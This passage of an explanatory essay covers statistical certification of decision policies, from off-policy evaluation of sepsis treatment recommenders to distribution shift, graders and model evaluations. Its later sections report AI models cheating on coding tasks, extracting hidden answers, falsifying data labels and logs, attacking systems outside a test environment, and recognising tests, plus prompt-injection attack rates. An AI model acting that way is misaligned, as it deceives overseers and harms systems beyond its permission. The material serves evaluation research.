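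The best-known policy learned from such records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes and then criticizes the system. It divides each stay into four-hour periods and assigns the patient in each period to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as heart rate and white-cell count. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, giving 25 combinations. Komorowski and colleagues used the records to estimate how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination. They then computed the combination with the best expected outcome in each state, scoring 90-day survival as +100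 and death as −100.

Komorowski and colleagues repeated this 500 times, rebuilding the states each time, and chose the policy with the highest value as estimated by weighted importance sampling. Its estimated value was far above that of the doctors' policy. Choosing the highest of 500 estimates inflates the chosen policy's score, as when a firm picks the best of many advisers. They also tested the policy on a separate database of 80,257 patients, which guards against this inflation but not against the problems that critics soon raised.

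The intervals around the estimates came from the bootstrap. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to Jeter and colleagues in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They acknowledge that weighted importance sampling can be biased and that the bootstrap interval may therefore be biased too, but they consider bootstrapping safe enough for healthcare. They cite Hanna and colleagues, but that group recommends exact bounds when a policy's safety must be strictly guaranteed.

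### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Patients in these records stay for an average of about 13 four-hour periods, so a typical patient has a positive weight only if a deterministic policy matches the doctors' choices about 13 times in a row.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, counted how many patients this leaves. They trained their own policy on the same database, with 750 states and 25 dose combinations, so their figures are for a policy similar to the AI Clinician, not the AI Clinician itself. Komorowski and Aldo Faisal, two of the AI Clinician's creators, are among the co-authors. Across 50 random splits of the data, an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a positive weight. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size. The usual formula also accounts for unequal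 weights and can't give a higher number.

About 21% of all the patients died. If the 25 were a fair sample with equal weights, a verifier could certify at 95% confidence that the new policy has a lower death rate only if at most one of the 25 died. With two deaths, the exact binomial upper limit on the death rate is 23%.

The matched patients were not a representative sample either. Their stays averaged 3.7 periods, because doctors and policy are much more likely to agree throughout a short stay than a long one. Even a policy that took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of six periods.

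Gottesman and colleagues then compared estimators. Those that did not normalize the weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A weighted doubly robust estimator put the learned policy ahead of the doctors, but the apparent advantage disappeared with weighted importance sampling, which uses no outcome model. The outcome model was too optimistic. It put the learned policy's value at about 70, while the doctors' value was about 30. Under the study's discounting of later outcomes, a value of 70 would require no deaths and an average stay of about seven periods instead of 13.

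The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping with different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatment choices. A verifier would have to evaluate each of these policies separately.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, summarize the finding as an effective sample size of "only a few dozen" and conclude that such methods will be most reliable for refining existing practice. Komorowski and Faisal also co-authored this paper, so the AI Clinician's creators and critics largely agree on this point.

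### Why withholding treatment can score well

Jeter and colleagues noticed that, in most of the AI Clinician's 500 runs, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Gottesman and colleagues, using weighted importance sampling, also found that never treating anyone seemed to beat every other policy they tried.

For example, suppose a hospital has 600 mildly ill patients and 400 severely ill ones. Doctors leave half of the mildly ill patients untreated, and 5% of mildly ill patients die with or without treatment. The doctors treat every severely ill patient, and 40% of them die. Overall, 81% of the doctors' patients survive.

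To evaluate a policy of never treating, the analyst can use only the 300 untreated mild cases, each with a weight of 2. Of these patients, 285 survived. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, 600, which leaves out the severe cases and gives a survival rate of 95%. Dividing by all 1,000 patients instead would give 57%, because it would count every severe case as a death. This safeguard would fail with the AI Clinician's scoring, where a missing patient would count as 0, halfway between survival and death.

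Komorowski and colleagues give essentially this explanation in their reply. The estimate for the zero-drug policy uses only patients who never received a drug, and these were the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do, whereas a strong bias towards untreated patients would lead it to recommend no treatment most of the time.

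This rules out the crudest version of the problem but not a milder one. Any fixed policy gets its score from the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations, and when there are few matches, those patients can be unusually healthy even if many of them received drugs. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy also recommended treatment in some cases, yet its matching patients had very short stays. They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records got aggressive treatment and many died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment as potentially better, though doctors had rarely tried it.

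Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician and showed a patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This is weak evidence about the original because their version used one-hour periods and a different group of 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues also reasonably object to judging a policy by one unusual patient.

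To support their model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient trajectories under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. This confirms that the model reproduces outcomes under the treatment patients got. The learned policy's value, however, depends on the model's predictions for treatment they didn't get, which this comparison doesn't test.

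A simpler way to judge a policy, which uses no weights, is to plot the death rate against the difference between the dose each patient got and the dose the policy recommends. If the curve is U-shaped, with the lowest death rate where the two doses agree, the policy appears to be right. But Gottesman and colleagues also got U-shaped curves for a random policy and for one that never treats. For vasopressors, the three policies' curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends a small dose produces such a curve.

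To examine how much such results depend on the analyst's choices, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, varying the learning algorithm, the estimator and the definition of the problem, including the reward. The algorithms' performance changed considerably with these choices, and under some of them random policies scored higher than learned ones. Published studies differ in these choices too. For example, some reward only survival, while others also reward improvements in a clinical risk score. An analyst who tries several combinations and reports the best is again choosing among many candidates, even if she has only one policy.

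### An unrecorded cause of treatment and death

More records would help with small effective samples. They don't help if doctors based their decisions on something the records leave out.

Suppose 10,000 patients have identical charts. Half of them look gravely ill to the doctor at the bedside, and the other half look fairly well, but nobody writes this down. Doctors give a vasopressor to 80% of the patients who look ill and 20% of those who look well. The drug reduces the death rate in both groups, from 50% to 40% among those who look ill and from 10% to 5% among those who look well.

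| | Patients in the records | Deaths in the records | Recorded death rate | True death rate if all 10,000 were treated this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug given | 5,000 | 1,650 | 33% | 22.5% |
| Drug withheld | 5,000 | 900 | 18% | 30% |

Withholding the drug would kill 750 more patients, but the records make withholding it look far safer. Based on the charts, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of treatment, so each matching record gets a weight of 2. The effective sample size is 5,000, and the usual 95% interval for the death rate without the drug is 18% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. With a million patients, the margin would shrink to 0.1 points around the same wrong value, and the records would contain no sign of the error.

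If the analyst knew whether each patient had looked ill or well, she could use the right weights. Patients who looked ill had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated one would have a weight of 5. Each untreated patient who looked well would have a weight of 1.25. The weighted deaths would be 500 × 5 + 400 × 1.25 = 3,000, or 30% of 10,000, which is correct.

In a sensitivity analysis, she instead assumes a limit on how strongly the unrecorded factor could have influenced treatment. One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes that each patient's true odds of treatment were at most Λ times higher or lower than the odds estimated from the charts. If the estimated odds are 1 to 1, the weight of an untreated patient lies between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ. She doesn't know which patients have the large weights, so she computes the estimate under the least and most favourable assignments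 of weights, keeping the total weight at 10,000.

With Λ = 2, each weight lies between 1.5 and 3. If all 900 patients who died untreated have the largest weight, the death rate is 900 × 3/10,000 = 27%. If they all have the smallest, it is 13.5%. With Λ = 4, the range is 11% to 45%. Here is how the two options compare:

| Assumed limit Λ | Death rate if drug withheld | Death rate if drug given |
|---|---|---|
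| 1 (no unrecorded factor) | 18% | 33% |
| 2 | 13.5% to 27% | 25% to 49.5% |
| 4 | 11% to 45% | 21% to 58% |

With Λ = 4, the 1,650 treated patients who died can't all have the largest weight, because each of the 3,350 survivors has a weight of at least 1.25. That leaves at most about 5,800 of the total weight, or 58%, for the patients who died.

The ranges start to overlap at Λ = 1.83, so an unrecorded factor that multiplies or divides the odds of treatment by that much could be enough to cancel the apparent advantage of withholding the drug. The true value of Λ in the example is 4. If the analyst had assumed Λ = 2, her range would have excluded the correct death rate of 30%. Each end of a range also needs the usual margin for sampling error.

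The analyst can't determine Λ from the records, but can get a sense of its scale by leaving out a factor that the charts do contain, such as a blood test, and measuring how much the estimated odds change. The bedside information might matter more than any blood test, so choosing Λ is ultimately a medical judgement. A certificate computed with the chosen Λ holds with its stated confidence only if that judgement is right.

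Longer treatment increases the uncertainty because the uncertainty in each decision's weight multiplies. Suppose that, according to the charts, doctors choose a given action half the time, and that Λ is only 1.1 for each decision. After 13 decisions, the largest possible weight of a trajectory is 1.1¹³, or about 3.5, times the smallest. An error of at most 10% in the odds at each step thus creates about as much uncertainty as Λ = 3.5 would for a single decision.

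### A language model that recommends doses

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most recent attempts. Its recommender starts with a language model, trained to imitate doctors, that takes a patient's measurements and gives a probability for each of 25 dose combinations. The system draws eight candidates from these probabilities, and a separate numerical model, the critic, estimates each candidate's long-term value. The system recommends the candidate with the highest estimate, favoring those on which the critic's two internal estimates roughly agree. Pei and colleagues derive a formula for the exact probability of every recommendation, so they can compute importance weights without simulating the system.

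They trained it on MIMIC-III and tested it on 500 patients held out from training. A patient who survives to leave hospital scores +1 and one who dies scores −1, discounted by 1% for each further four-hour period. The true value of any policy therefore lies between −1 and 1. They used a weighted doubly robust estimator and also reported the estimate from fitted Q evaluation alone.

The recommender's estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors, a gain of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). At the average length of stay in the test group, a policy under which nobody died would score about 0.92. If stays remained equally long, 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients died, whereas 15% actually did. Pei and colleagues warn against reading their values as changes in mortality, and their published diagnostics support that warning.

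| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Fitted Q evaluation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as estimated from the records | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 |
| Recommender | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Numerical model that imitates doctors | −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896) | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Critic alone, favouring doses it rates highly | 1.136 (0.858 to 1.341) | 0.617 | 2.7 |
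| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The recommender's effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500. By the end of treatment, a single patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. (The doctors' figure of 500 is automatic, because a policy compared with itself gives every patient a weight of 1.)

Two of the values in the table are impossible. The critic alone scored 1.136 when the maximum is 1, and random doses scored below −1. The third row is also worrying, because a model trained to copy doctors should have about the same value as the doctors. Its estimate was −0.481, which even without the discount would mean that about three-quarters of its patients died. Its interval is at least wide enough to include the doctors' 0.667. The recommender's interval is much narrower, although its effective sample size is even smaller.

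Pei and colleagues also limited the ratio of the recommender's probability to the doctors' at each step to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. Most of these must have been below the lower limit. If the estimate of the doctors' policy is right, the ratio averages 1 over the doctors' decisions, so by Markov's inequality it can reach 20 in at most about 5% of them. So in at least 42% of the recorded decisions, the doctors did something that the recommender would do less than a twentieth as often as they did. Removing the limits changed the result only slightly, to 0.877, but both results rely on the same outcome predictions.

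Pei and colleagues place more trust in the result because the doubly robust estimate and fitted Q evaluation both favour the recommender, and the two methods tend to fail in different ways. But the two estimates are only partly independent, because the doubly robust estimate includes the fitted Q predictions. Those predictions alone give a gain of 0.118. The corrections add the other 0.096, and they increasingly depend on one or two patients as treatment continues.

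The interval could be so narrow because Pei and colleagues resampled the 500 patients without refitting any model, which leaves out errors in the outcome predictions and in the estimated doctors' policy. They also kept the number of deaths the same in every resample. With 500 patients, chance variation in that number alone would give the doctors' value a margin of about 0.06, compared with about 0.02 for the reported interval, though some of this variation cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from the other's. Resampling these records also cannot account for an unrecorded factor that affected both treatment and death.

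Pei and colleagues concede most of this. They write that exact probabilities make it possible to apply off-policy evaluation but don't make it precise, and that the intervals don't include the effect of retraining. They add that unmeasured clinical factors may matter and that any clinical use would require prospective evaluation. They also found that replacing the language model with a numerical model didn't reduce the estimated gain, so the result isn't evidence that a language model chooses better doses.

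### Policies that stay close to recorded practice

In the 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only actions that doctors took and policies that resemble the doctors' own. They also suggest policies that assign some probability to several actions instead of always choosing one, so more patients have a positive weight.

The AI Clinician already had a restriction of this kind, because it could recommend only doses that doctors gave fairly often. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time. But even with this restriction, few patients may match the policy over a whole course of treatment. If the policy recommends a dose that doctors choose 5% of the time, about 50 of 1,000 patients match it, and only two or three match if it recommends such a dose twice.

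A policy that makes recommendations only where doctors are already divided preserves far more of the data. Suppose the policy follows the doctors' usual mixture of choices at most decisions, so that these decisions multiply a patient's weight by exactly 1. Each of 1,000 patients also faces one decision where doctors split evenly between two doses, and the policy always recommends the same one. Half the patients received that dose, each with a weight of 2, so the effective sample size is 500. If the policy instead chooses its preferred dose 75% of the time, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the effective sample size is 800. With three such decisions per patient, the effective sample size is 512, and no weight exceeds 3.4. Ordinary finite-sample bounds then work reasonably well.

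Because the policy changes only a few decisions, the possible improvement is smaller. Unrecorded causes are also still a problem. If doctors disagree because they trained at different hospitals, their choices are nearly as good as random assignment. But if they give different doses because one patient looks worse than another with the same chart, the records have the same problem as those in the vasopressor example, and a large effective sample size would make the wrong answer look precise. The analyst needs to find out why the doctors differed, usually by asking them.

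Pei and colleagues applied a related restriction to policies for vasopressor doses only, using data from 571 patients at a second hospital, Peking University Third Hospital. They mixed each policy with the doctors' estimated policy until every action was between a twentieth and 20 times as likely as under the doctors' policy. They also reduced the new policy's share until, in validation data, the effective sample size at every step was at least 10 and at least a tenth of the number of patients, and no patient carried more than a tenth of the weight.

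With these limits, the estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172, so the data no longer showed that the recommender was better than the doctors. Random doses, mixed in the same way, scored 0.330, the same as the doctors, with an interval of −0.063 to 0.060 for the difference. If a mixture is close enough to current practice for the records to support an estimate, its value may not differ detectably from that of current practice. The second hospital's patients were also sicker, and 34% of them died, so the restriction may not explain the whole drop from 0.214. The estimate applies to the mixture, not to the recommender used on its own.

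### From recommendations to treatment

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first evaluated another sepsis adviser on 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Their adviser finds the 100 most similar cases in the records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61) on a scale that combines survival with changes in the severity of illness.

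The advantage disappeared in some complex cases, where the plausible treatments differed widely. In these cases the adviser's estimated value was 1.43 points lower than the doctors', although the interval ran from −4.21 to 1.83. The drop compared with other patients was statistically significant. Doctors may well want advice most in these cases, and the treatments recorded for them may well be the most varied, so a favourable average over all patients could be misleading for a policy that gives advice only when the choice is difficult.

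Sivaraman and colleagues then ran a randomized experiment on how doctors use such advice. They gave 228 American critical-care physicians four to six written cases each, drawn from real records and chosen for their complexity. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the adviser's output. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%.

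The physicians did better than the adviser because they often adapted its advice. When a recommendation was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, such as a similar amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. Physicians who saw only a list of options to avoid chose a top-rated treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation.

Off-policy evaluation estimates what would happen if doctors followed the adviser every time. In a hospital, doctors would see the advice and then make their own decisions, and the value of this policy can be higher or lower than the adviser's. The old records contain no decisions made with the advice, so they can't supply this policy's probabilities. The experiment measured such decisions directly, but it used the panel's opinion of them rather than patient outcomes.

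Komorowski and colleagues say that the AI Clinician needs testing in clinical trials before doctors use it. A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without an adviser would measure the combined policy of doctor and adviser. It would also remove the problem of unrecorded causes, because chance would decide which care each patient got. The trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in deaths from 20% to 18% at the usual 5% significance level, or about 900 in each group to detect a reduction to 15%.

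## When use differs from the test

Even a large randomized trial measures an adviser's value only for patients and hospitals like those that took part. If next year's patients are different, the certificate is still true of the earlier ones, but a verifier has to know how much the adviser's average value could have changed before relying on the certificate for the new ones.

### Two limits on the change

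Sort the cases into kinds. Let p(x) be the share of test cases that are of kind x, q(x) the share of cases in use, and f(x) the policy's failure rate on that kind. The overall failure rate is Σ p(x) f(x) in the test and Σ q(x) f(x) in use. If no kind is more than Γ times as common in use as in the test, then q(x) ≤ Γ p(x) for every kind, and therefore

Σ q(x) f(x) ≤ Γ Σ p(x) f(x).

The failure rate can grow by a factor of at most Γ, so a certified limit of u in the test becomes a limit of Γu in use, with the same confidence.

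Suppose the customs adviser is wrong about 10% of containers of frozen food and no others. Frozen food makes up 1% of the containers in the test, so the tested failure rate is 0.1%. Then a new shipping line raises the share of frozen food to 20%, and the failure rate becomes 20% × 10%, or 2%. Frozen food is now 20 times as common, so 2% is the highest rate the bound allows. If the inspector expects Γ to be as high as 20 and can accept a failure rate of 1% in use, she has to certify a failure rate of at most 0.05% in the test.

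The other bound uses the total variation distance, which is the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the kinds that became more common. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the policy's value can change by at most this distance, because at worst every case that disappeared had an outcome of 1 and every case that replaced it has an outcome of 0. In the example the distance is 0.19, which would allow a failure rate of 19.1%, so the Γ bound is much tighter. But if a kind of container appears that the test lacked, Γ is infinite and that bound gives no limit. If this new kind makes up 2% of the traffic and the rest keeps its old proportions, the distance is 0.02, and the failure rate can rise by at most two percentage points.

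Both limits rely on the policy doing as well on each kind of case in use as it did in the test. If smugglers start hiding drugs in frozen fish, f(x) itself may change. The inspector would then have to count frozen food with drugs as a separate kind of case.

### What the inspector can do about Γ

The test sample contains no information about q(x). Among 15,000 test containers, the inspector would find about 150 of frozen food, with 15 failures among them, whether frozen food's share next year is 1% or 20%. She has to get Γ from a source other than the test sample.

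If she has the shipping papers for the new traffic, she can count the containers of frozen food without opening them. She can then give each old test container an importance weight of q(x)/p(x), which is 20 for frozen food and about 0.81 for everything else. The 15 failures count as 300 out of 15,000, or 2%. As with old decision records, unequal weights reduce precision, and the effective sample size falls to about 3,200.

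Reweighting corrects only for differences that she knows about and can see in the papers. If the adviser's mistakes depend on how tightly the crates are packed, and the papers don't mention packing, her weights will be wrong in the same way as the weights were for patients whose appearance nobody recorded.

She can also keep opening a random sample of containers after the adviser goes into use, including some that it would let pass. A confidence sequence lets her check the results every week without raising her chance of a false alarm. But at 50 containers a week, she needs 12 weeks to collect the 600 that give a five-point margin, and the average could hide a sudden rise in failures for much of that time. A change in the mix is easier to notice, because among 50 containers she would expect about ten of frozen food instead of one or none. Both checks cover only containers that have already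 arrived, and next month's may be different again.

### Where the changes come from

A policy may be applied to a new population, as when Pei and colleagues' sepsis recommender was applied to records from a second hospital, where patients were sicker. For language models, the new population can be a new type of task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and others on a model that had learned to cheat in its coding exercises and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but continued to misbehave as an agent, when it took actions instead of just answering. A correct certificate from the chat tests could therefore have been useless for judging the model's behavior as an agent.

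The population can also change while the product and its users stay nominally the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of coding tasks from the company's own employees, in which the models reasoned about grading and monitoring more often than in OpenAI's previous such measurement. OpenAI attributes the increase to a change in the conversations and cautions that employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

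Users may change their behaviour because of the advice. The physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, for example, often adapted a recommendation instead of following it. At the port, importers who learn that vague descriptions lead to inspections may start writing detailed ones. The adviser's past recommendations would then have changed the papers it reads. A test run before anyone acted on the advice can't include this effect.

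Some people deliberately search for inputs that make a policy fail. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on a version with its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks, so their results can't be compared directly. But repetition alone can make success much more likely. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once 3% of the time with 15 attempts and 88% of the time with 1,000. Someone who finds an input that works can also send it repeatedly, so there is no useful limit on Γ.

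Finally, a provider may replace the certified policy without changing its name. Kaplan cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. More recently, Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A verifier who can reach a model only through its provider's service can't keep a sealed copy, so she has to test again after any update, announced or not.

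Repeated tests will also differ by chance. Kaplan gives the example of a misbehaviour rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each test had 1,000 questions, failures would rise from four to nine, and an unchanged model could easily produce that difference. He therefore compares two samples from the same model before looking for differences between models.

Even a change of settings can affect how often a model misbehaves. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, training with three-quarters harmful advice produced no more misbehaviour than training with correct advice. When he switched the reasoning off, misbehaviour rose steadily with the share of harmful advice. He tested only one small model, which he had altered on purpose, but the result is a good reason to treat the reasoning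 setting as part of the policy.

### Systems that recognise a test

Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model can always do so, the test and use have no cases in common. Γ is then infinite and the total variation distance is 1, so neither bound limits how much worse the model could behave in use.

A verifier can try to make test cases look like real ones. If the total variation distance between the two is D and a case is equally likely to come from the test or from use, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + D)/2. For the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and it picked the real one 57.4% of the time. If no system could do better, D would be at most 0.15. That accuracy is close to chance, but a D of 0.15 would still allow a failure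 rate up to 15 percentage points higher in use than in the test, which is far too loose a bound for serious misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one task in a thousand. Another model, including the one under test, may also be a better guesser. The UK's AI Security Institute has also simulated work inside an AI company and examined how well models could tell it from real use (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

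Researchers usually measure recognition by how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured this on tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of experimental training for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The training hadn't included tests of this kind. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI adds that such recognition stayed at zero on tests of capability.

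Here are the newest comparable figures, all from the GPT-6 Astra system card:

| Material | Model | Share with voiced recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replay of 54,218 employee tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
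| Replay of 54,218 employee tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Original employee traffic | Several models | 0.76% |

The rate depends heavily on the test, so the rise from 20.6% to 41.1% is not a measured trend. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another set of tests in which the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. A simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a test of honesty contained no sign that the model recognised the test. The prompts also differed in subject and style, so the classifier may have relied partly on those differences.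 Still, the fact that a model rarely mentions being tested is weak evidence that it mistakes the test for real use.

Recognising a test also doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. In one of the tests during o3's training, the model could lie to a safety board about how much power it wanted. Over training, it reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting experiments. When Schoen and others inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and others did something similar with open models and found at most small effects on their answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it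 as separate things.

Anthropic's results fall between these. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model says it recognises a test much more often than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects". When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also ask in real use.

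A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacks only when it is right that the environment is simulated, the result overstates the danger. But the institute notes that other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly calling parts of an environment simulated.

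Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra show that a narrow interval on a test rate can be weak evidence about behaviour outside the test. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The exact binomial upper limit on Astra's rate in such runs is about 0.26% at 95% confidence. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation. In the replay of employee tasks, Astra got 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol got 73. The reduction was about as large in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so recognition that the models stated doesn't explain it, though recognition they didn't state still could.

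Later training can make the problem harder to see. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, the share of samples with explicit reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% late in the original training to 2.7% in the released model. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned to leave that reasoning unstated.

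### When the score is wrong

A sample from exactly the right population still gives the wrong answer if the outcome measure is wrong. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

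If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

The first interval excludes the other two estimates because it covers only chance variation under one scoring rule, not the choice of rule. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model could do if it didn't cheat. Discarding the attempts that involve cheating doesn't solve this, because the tasks on which the model cheats may be harder than the rest.

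A score can also be accurate but measure only part of what matters. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) ran a live test with about 26.5 million impressions at the online shop OTTO. They compared recommender settings that differed in how well they predicted clicks on past data. A 1% improvement in this prediction score was associated with 0.9% more clicks per impression but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. Units sold still rose, so the shop could accept this tradeoff, but a certificate for clicks alone would not have shown the drop in purchases per click.

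### Correcting an automatic grader

People can't read millions of outputs, so evaluators often use a language model to grade them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the relation

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × failure rate.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it flags. Feng and colleagues estimate both from a small human-labelled sample. They use these estimates to convert the highest acceptable failure rate into a threshold for the flagged rate, then lower that threshold to allow for chance errors in the estimates.

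The grader's false-positive rate limits how small a failure rate the method can certify. Suppose a grader flags 90% of failures and 1% of good outputs. It will flag 1.09% of outputs from a model that fails once in a thousand, and 1% from a model that never fails. To tell these models apart, the verifier has to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. According to Feng and colleagues' formula, if people labelled 34,000 outputs, a model that never fails would still have only a 50% chance of passing a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence, no matter how many more outputs the grader scored. Without a grader, people could certify the same limit by checking 3,000 outputs and finding no failures.

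Graders are more useful when failures are common. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, takes the grader's average over a large sample and corrects it with a small one that people have also labelled:

estimate = average grade in the large sample + average of (human label − grade) in the small sample.

Mandyam and colleagues used the same idea to correct synthetic patient records. If both samples come from the same population, the correction removes the grader's bias on average, even when nobody knows why the grader errs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for samples of any size.

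Suppose a grader flags 6% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 500 and find 20 failures. The grader flags 18 of these 20, along with 12 good outputs. It therefore overstates the failure rate in this sample by two percentage points, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 is 4%. The 95% interval is plus or minus 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 from the 500 human labels alone. Adding the grader is therefore worth about 130 more human labels. If 200 of the 500 outputs had been failures, with the same 14 disagreements, the combined data would have been worth about 3,000 human labels.

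These intervals rely on the normal approximation. To guarantee that the chance of error is at most δ, the verifier can bound the two averages separately, allowing each bound half of δ. But a disagreement can be anything from −1 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin for the 500 human labels is about 12 points. With very few labels, even the approximate intervals are unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can then do worse than ordinary methods, and its software requires at least 15 labels. At a failure rate of 4%, more than half of all 15-label samples would contain no failures.

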